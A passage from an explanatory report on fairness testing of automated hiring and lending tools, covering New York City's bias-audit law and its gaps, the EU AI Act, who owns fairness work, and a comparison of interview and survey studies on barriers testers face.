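An engineering team may still have to supply the data, which should normally come from real use of the tool. Employers can't fill gaps by inferring applicants' race or sex, although US lenders do. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for it. A tester could run the same calculations before each release and warn the employer of a poor result, but the law doesn't require this.

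Local Law 144 also sets no passing score, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be 190 people out of 10,000. DCWP's answers limit how long each audit can be used but don't mention a new audit when the tool changes. A supplier that updates its model every month could therefore release a dozen versions between audits.

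An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose a screening tool gives these invented results:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office jobs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

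The published ratio would be a perfect 1, even though the tool favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs. A tester who broke the figures down by job would see both gaps. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found real hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### How the city has enforced it

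Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks.

The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that only three of investigators' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place, and that DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

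The small number of complaints is weak evidence of how well employers were complying. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never mentioned one. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more proactive reviews.

Lawyers now expect tougher enforcement in New York City. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, along with their pricing models and chatbots. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

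Tougher enforcement would probably lead more employers to commission audits and publish the results. It might also lead them to ask their software suppliers for better figures, and a supplier that expects this request every year has a reason to check before each release. But this pressure reaches testers only through employers and suppliers, and until it does, auditors and lawyers do most of the work.

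### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts more of the duty on the companies that build the software. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, must examine their training and test data for possible bias. They must also have a quality management system that covers testing procedures and sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Companies that only use high-risk systems have lighter duties, such as monitoring how the systems work.

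The Act leaves each developer to decide whether a tester, a data scientist or a compliance officer looks for bias. But somebody has to write that decision down, which would be an improvement on most of the teams in these interviews. The company could then use a tester's records of paired tests and their results as part of its evidence that it had looked for bias. The duties don't apply to these hiring and lending systems until 2 December 2027, so there is no enforcement record to judge them by. A company could also meet them with paperwork alone, using a document like the one the regulatory officer prepared for the machine-learning developer's team.

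### Who should own the work

The simplest arrangement is to name one owner for fairness. Testers then have someone to report failures to, and someone will notice if the check is dropped from the plan. The regulatory officer who prepared the ethics document was a kind of owner, but that did not give the developer a requirement to work to. An owner probably needs some say over releases as well as documents. None of the interview studies compares teams with and without an owner.

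De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest giving fairness testing to dedicated staff, or to a mixed group whose members know about testing, ethics and the social effects of AI. Such a group could cover most of the knowledge needed and let a tester help decide what counts as a failure. But in Boufaied and colleagues' study, bringing people from different jobs together did not guarantee time for fairness testing in the schedule. Seven participants already had people from several jobs interpreting fairness requirements, and the paper lists at least three of the seven among those who left fairness out of their trade-offs. Their groups may have been poorly run, or may have met only to discuss requirements.

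Boufaied and colleagues recommend that organizations set a policy in advance on which goal takes priority when fairness conflicts with another goal, and discuss such conflicts during project planning. At that stage, it is at least still possible to change a deadline. They haven't tested this advice.

Only specialist teams outside the product group, like the compliance teams in Andrus and colleagues' study, have evidence of real power over releases. The study doesn't measure whether customers got fairer decisions, and ordinary testers don't get access to the group labels under this arrangement. A specialist team is also expensive, so a software team of six with one model is unlikely to have one.

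A company with more than 70 teams, like the one in South America, could try different arrangements in different teams and count how many planned fairness checks the teams ran and how many failures they fixed before release. Nobody seems to have published such figures.

If the paired CV test fails and a smaller company wants to release the screener anyway, it could start by having the manager responsible for hiring sign a record of the failure and the reason for going ahead. The tester would still have to run the test and report the result, but the manager would have to justify the release. The computer vision engineer who told the supervisor about unresolved fairness issues was already doing the reporting part.

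## Which barriers recur across studies

A barrier found at one company may be specific to that company or to how the researchers asked about it. Comparing studies helps separate such barriers from those that most teams face. The 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues is a natural baseline, which they describe as the first systematic investigation of how commercial machine-learning teams deal with fairness.

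### The 2019 baseline

The 35 interviewees came from 25 product teams at ten major companies. Six product managers gave half-hour preliminary interviews, and the other 29 interviewees talked for 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers went through each stage of development, from collecting data to repairing the product, and asked about times when the team had found a fairness problem. They then told interviewees to imagine returning to that moment with a magical helper who could answer any question, which encouraged them to mention needs even if they knew of no solution.

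Most of the interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics, and they often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. An engineer who worked on image classification said you find out "if someone raises hell online". The interviewees' teams did look for security risks in advance.

One team that built image-captioning software designed a test set around problems it thought might occur, and found that the software often described female doctors as nurses. The team traced this to imbalances in the training data, but fixed it by having the software write "healthcare professional" for both jobs. A tester could have designed that test set and suggested that fix without knowing how to train a model.

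The same team had more trouble when customers complained that the software misidentified celebrities from some countries. The team needed more photographs, but none of its members knew what those celebrities looked like.

Holstein and colleagues then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none. Of those asked, 49% said their team had found potential fairness problems, and 80% of the rest suspected there might be some they had missed. Automated fairness tests were rare. Of the roughly 69 people asked about them, about 14 said it was very or extremely accurate that their team ran them.

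The survey is less useful for ranking the barriers. Respondents rated 14 kinds of help, such as estimating how much more data to collect or predicting the side effects of a repair. Between 52% and 71% of those asked said each would be very or extremely useful. People rarely reject free help, so these ratings are weak evidence of which problem holds teams back most.

The sample may also be missing the companies with the worst problems. Many people declined to be interviewed, often because they feared that their employer's name would reach the press. The results are seven years old, and automated testing may have become more common since.

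### What later studies added

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues interviewed managers from ten teams at three technology companies, then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops. In the workshops, each team had to plan a disaggregated evaluation, a fairness check that measures a system's performance separately for each demographic group.

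Most teams had no standard metric to start from. One team usually judged its text-prediction system by how often people accepted its suggestions, but a team member doubted that usage measured success. On a fraud-detection team, the people responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, while the business side didn't want to flag almost every client. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team gave in to the business side. Those discussions didn't include the people whose transfers the system might block by mistake.

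Teams also had trouble getting demographic data. Several considered asking their own colleagues for it because they had no approved way to collect it from users. One participant warned that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us".

The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning during the two to six weeks between workshops. When the teams came back, none had discussed the topics from the first workshop, although some had other fairness work under way.

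Other researchers have focused on organisations. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed industry practitioners about how a company's culture and structure affect responsible AI work, and found that incentives often conflicted with it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with practitioners on a fairness checklist. They found that product schedules left too little time for fairness, and that people who raised concerns feared social consequences and damage to their chances of promotion. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners adapt such a checklist and found tensions over who owned the process.

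In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) surveyed people recruited through Prolific, which pays research participants, and kept 117 of 197 responses. Respondents compared fairness with six other qualities, such as accuracy and security, in fields they knew. They rated fairness as less important in most fields, though in law they rated it above accuracy.

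Respondents to the survey by Ferrara and colleagues reported much more experience with fairness methods than people in the interview studies did. About 73% had used at least one type of formal fairness definition at work, and at least 60% had experience with each of five toolkits. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, hardly anyone used an explicit fairness metric. Much of the difference probably comes from selection, because the survey excluded 32 people who had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. Some people may also have overstated their experience to qualify for the survey, which was paid.

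Two other surveys concern tools. According to Deng and colleagues, Lee and Singh used interviews and a survey to compare what fairness toolkits offer with what practitioners need. *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed 136 education researchers and practitioners and found that better auditing processes and tools were among their needs.

### Papers that share interviews or authors

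Counting papers overstates the evidence if several papers describe the same interviews. The South American company study by de Souza Santos and colleagues almost certainly describes the same interviews as a paper from a year earlier, *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024), which reports how software professionals recognise and deal with bias. Fairness debt is the result of shortcuts that save a team effort now but make unfairness harder to correct later, with serious consequences for society.

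Participants in the 2024 paper noticed bias when a model's output didn't match reality or when it worked better for some groups than for others. One said their model had recognised only actions performed by white people. Participants responded to bias by collecting more varied data, adjusting models and recruiting more diverse teams. One described responding to a failure as crisis management, which meant making it very clear that the product was still in development.

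It makes sense to count the two papers as one study, because both report interviews with 22 people on the same four types of project, between 1 June and 5 July 2024, in rounds of seven, seven and eight. However, the 2024 paper lists three testers and five people with PhDs, while the 2025 paper lists four testers and one person with a PhD. Interview lengths also differ, at 23 to 42 minutes in the 2024 paper and 15 to 25 in the 2025 paper. Perhaps the shorter times cover only the part about testing.

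Much of the recent evidence comes from the University of Calgary. Ronnie de Souza Santos, who works there, co-wrote both papers on the South American company, the tool audit by Nguyen and colleagues, and the interview study by Boufaied and colleagues. The interview study's three authors all work at Calgary.

Two studies from Delft University of Technology probably also share many of the same interviews. *Who Cares About Fairness* (Biedma Nunez, 2022), a bachelor's thesis that Agathe Balayn supervised, reports interviews with 30 practitioners, as does the 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues. Both used the task of predicting which patients would return to hospital, and both samples include an industrial designer and ten newcomers to fairness toolkits or to the subject.

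The earlier American studies used separate samples but share authors. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote the 2019 baseline and all three Madaio studies. Holstein, Lee and Singh also co-wrote the toolkit study by Deng and colleagues.

### The studies compared

In this table, "expertise" includes knowledge of the people affected as well as technical skill, and "time and ownership" includes cases where fairness has low priority.

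| Study | Year | Method | Sample, and testers in it | Barriers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 2019 | Interviews, survey | 35 interviewees, no testers listed; 267 survey respondents | Definitions, data, tools, expertise, integration, time and ownership, opaque models |
| Andrus and colleagues | 2020 | Interviews | 38 practitioners, no testers listed | Data |
| Rakova and colleagues | 2020 | Interviews | Industry practitioners | Time and ownership |
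| Madaio and colleagues | 2020 | Design of a checklist | AI practitioners | Time and ownership |
| Madaio and colleagues | 2021 | Interviews, workshops | 33 practitioners, no testers listed | Definitions, data, expertise, time and ownership |
| Lee and Singh | 2021 | Interviews, survey | Industry practitioners | Tools |
| Deng and colleagues | 2022 | Observed task, interviews, survey | 11 interviewees, no testers listed; 56 survey respondents | Tools, expertise, integration, time and ownership |
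| *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* | 2022 | Survey | 136 education researchers and practitioners | Tools |
| Biedma Nunez; Balayn and colleagues | 2022, 2023 | Interviews with a task | 30 practitioners, no testers listed | Tools, expertise |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 2023 | Survey | 117 people with machine-learning experience; testers not a target role | Tools, time and ownership |
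| Madaio and colleagues | 2024 | Adaptation of a checklist | AI practitioners | Time and ownership |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2024 | Trial of tools | 41 tools; no outside testers | Tools, expertise |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues; de Souza Santos and colleagues | 2024, 2025 | Interviews | 22 staff at one company, 4 of them testers (18%) in the 2025 paper | Definitions, data, tools, expertise, time and ownership, opaque models |
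| Boufaied and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews | 26 practitioners, no testers listed | Definitions, data, expertise, time and ownership |
| Das and colleagues | 2025 | Analysis of code and online discussions | 204 projects and 4,212 discussions | Definitions, data, tools |
| Nirujan and colleagues | 2026 | Review | 44 studies | Integration |

A barrier missing from a row may still exist in the workplace. Rakova and colleagues, for example, studied organisations, so their work doesn't show that the same companies had all the data they needed.

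### Which barriers pass

A barrier can reasonably be called recurrent if research groups with no authors in common found it in different samples and by different methods.

Lack of time and ownership is the barrier that recurs most clearly across the studies. Product teams at large companies, staff at one South American company and paid survey respondents all put fairness behind other goals. The workshops add evidence from behaviour, because teams that had agreed to take part still did no more planning on their own. This barrier is also the hardest to attribute to a lack of technical skill, since most people in these samples build models for a living.

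Missing data also recurs across studies, especially data on which group each person belongs to. Practitioners reported it in interviews with several research groups, and Madaio and colleagues saw it stop teams while they were planning a test. The analysis of online discussions by Das and colleagues is weaker evidence. Datasets were the largest topic there, but many of those posts could be about problems such as loading a file, rather than missing records of people's ethnicity.

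Difficulty with tools counts as a recurring barrier because the evidence includes attempts to use them. Nguyen and colleagues tried to install them, and Deng and colleagues watched practitioners misapply them. However, most respondents to the 2023 survey had experience with the well-known toolkits. For people who already work in machine learning, getting access to tools may be a smaller problem than finding one that suits their product.

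Unclear definitions count as a recurring barrier, despite some contrary evidence. At least 65 of the 117 respondents to that survey rated group fairness definitions as highly clear, and at least as many rated them highly useful. However, choosing a definition is harder than understanding one, and the fraud-detection team would have had the same argument even if everyone had understood every formula.

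Lack of expertise recurs across studies in the sense of not knowing enough about the people affected. The captioning team couldn't recognise foreign celebrities, and some teams in the workshops drew on their own members' experiences to choose which groups to test. Of the 30 people Biedma Nunez interviewed, 26 wanted to work closely with clients or experts in the field.

There is much less evidence that testers lack machine-learning expertise. It comes mainly from the Calgary group, which found that the installable tools required this expertise and that testers at one company often had little or no training in fairness. *Bita* (2025), a paper about an assistant for testers, also states that many testers lack machine-learning expertise, but cites earlier work for this. The finding that testers play only a small part in fairness testing comes from the Calgary group's study of that one company.

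Poor integration with the release pipeline only narrowly qualifies as a recurring barrier. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that they had no standard process, and practitioners in the toolkit study wanted tools that fit into their work. Those two studies share an author, so the independent support comes from Nirujan and colleagues' review. Practitioners' desire for integration also doesn't prove that its absence stops anyone from testing.

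Model opacity does not count as a recurring barrier, because the studies describe different problems. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees struggled to find the cause of a fairness problem inside a model, while the participants in South America complained mostly about models that gave meaningless answers. Neither problem prevents a tester from running a paired test.

### Answers that depend on the question

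Some findings closely follow the researchers' questions. The workshops required each team to choose a metric, decide which groups to compare and find data, and the paper lists these same three tasks as the main difficulties. The difficulties are real, since the researchers watched the teams struggle with them. But the list doesn't establish whether they matter more than tasks the workshops left out, such as writing a bug report.

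Many interviewers also ask about difficulties directly. *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024), for example, studied practitioners' challenges along with their understanding and strategies. A participant who has never tried to test for fairness can still think of a plausible obstacle, so counting how many people name each obstacle measures which ones come to mind, and these may not be the ones that stop the work.

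The reported need for one kind of tool seems to depend largely on whether people are asked about it. In the 2019 interviews, an engineer who worked on essay scoring suggested a tool, close to a paired test, that would rewrite an essay in another group's style and check whether the score changed. The researchers asked about such tools in the survey, and 68% of respondents rated them very or extremely useful. The survey can't show how many respondents would have thought of such a tool themselves, or how many would use one.

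An interviewer can change participants' minds. When Biedma Nunez described demographic parity to people who had never heard of it, they all thought it was a good indicator of fairness. After he explained its limitations with real examples, they all thought nobody should use it to estimate fairness. Their later answers are poor evidence of how they would choose a metric at work.

Participants seem less likely to have raised deadlines because of the questions they were asked. None of the six questions printed in the South American study's interview guide mentions time, yet several participants complained about it. Later rounds also covered the challenge of fitting fairness into development, which could have prompted those complaints. But fairness also appears as a low priority in the surveys and in what the workshop teams did between sessions.

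### Four testers in about 195 interviews

Seven interview studies in the table report enough about participants' jobs to look for testers: Holstein et al., Andrus et al., Deng et al., Balayn et al., Boufaied et al., de Souza Santos et al., and Madaio et al. (2021). Of the roughly 195 people interviewed, four (2%) are identified as testers. There could be a few more, because the workshop study groups some participants under "technical individual contributor", which could include testers.

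All four worked at the South American company. De Souza Santos and colleagues don't say whether any of them had machine-learning training, so none of the interviewees is known to be a tester without that expertise.

The surveys don't fill the gap in evidence about testers without machine-learning expertise. The 2019 survey was open to anyone on a team that built machine-learning products, so testers could have answered, but the published results don't report their views separately. The 2023 survey mostly excluded people without that expertise. It required programming skills and knowledge of data-science languages, and the researchers discarded responses from anyone who hadn't developed machine-learning systems professionally.

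Respondents to the 2023 survey also said which roles a team needs to manage fairness, including data engineers, data scientists, software engineers, managers and ethics experts. For monitoring the ethical quality of the developed model, 81 of the 117 respondents chose managers and 63 chose ethics experts. Testers don't appear in the results, but it's unclear whether respondents thought they were unnecessary or the survey didn't offer them as an option.

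Researchers do not appear to have asked a sample of testers without machine-learning expertise why they don't test for fairness. The South American study came closest because its researchers began with testers. A larger study could also include testers who have never worked on an AI project. They may not know that fairness testing exists, or may assume that data scientists handle it. Researchers are unlikely to find either barrier by interviewing AI teams.

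Some barriers that data scientists face also affect testers. Missing data on applicants' ethnicity hinders anyone who wants to compare ethnic groups, and a deadline affects the whole team. Findings about knowledge and tools are harder to extend to testers. A toolkit that frustrates a data scientist would probably frustrate a tester more, but a tester might not use the toolkit at all and instead enter matched pairs of applications through the customer's screen.

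### Whether removing a barrier leads to more testing

Most of these studies report what people say gets in their way. To show that something is a barrier, researchers would have to remove it and measure whether people test more or find more bugs.

In a laboratory study, AdaTest, a tool that suggests test sentences, helped people with no technical background find failures much faster. This is good evidence that thinking up test cases by hand slows people down. It doesn't show that a company's testers would use the tool at work, or that they would have the time and authority to act on the results.

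The workshops by Madaio and colleagues removed a different barrier for a few hours by giving teams a structured process, a researcher to lead them and time to plan. The teams made progress during the sessions but not between them, which suggests that guidance alone isn't enough. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers only encouraged the teams to continue. The result might have been different if a manager had told them to.

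Biedma Nunez gave the ten people who were new to fairness toolkits one task to do without a toolkit, then a demonstration and a second task to do with one. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but the tasks used different data. Participants had also spent about an hour looking for problems in a dataset by the time they began the second task, so any improvement could have come from practice. One experienced participant doubted that a toolkit would help people find harms they weren't already aware of. A year later, Balayn and colleagues still described the effect of toolkits on practice as unclear.

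*Bita*, a chatbot-style assistant, is the remedy aimed most directly at testers. It suggests fairness problems a system might have, reviews test plans and writes charters for exploratory testing, which are short briefs on what to investigate. Its creators demonstrated these functions on real AI systems and compared its features with those of other tools. The demonstration shows that the assistant can produce relevant material, but not whether testers find more fairness bugs with it.

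Researchers have many other remedies to test. *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (2024) collected 28 practices from the literature, covering six stages of development, and left measuring their effect on fairness metrics to future work.

An experiment with testers wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose researchers plant one fairness bug in a loan system, and 30% of testers find it when they have only a vague requirement. If a precise requirement raises that to 50%, the number of testers needed in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is

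$n=\dfrac{2.8^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.5\times0.5)}{0.2^2}\approx90$.

If the researchers also gave a random half of each group the applicants' sex and ethnicity, the experiment with the same 180 testers could show whether a clear requirement or better data helps more. It would leave out the pressure of a release date, so a company would still have to repeat the comparison on real projects.
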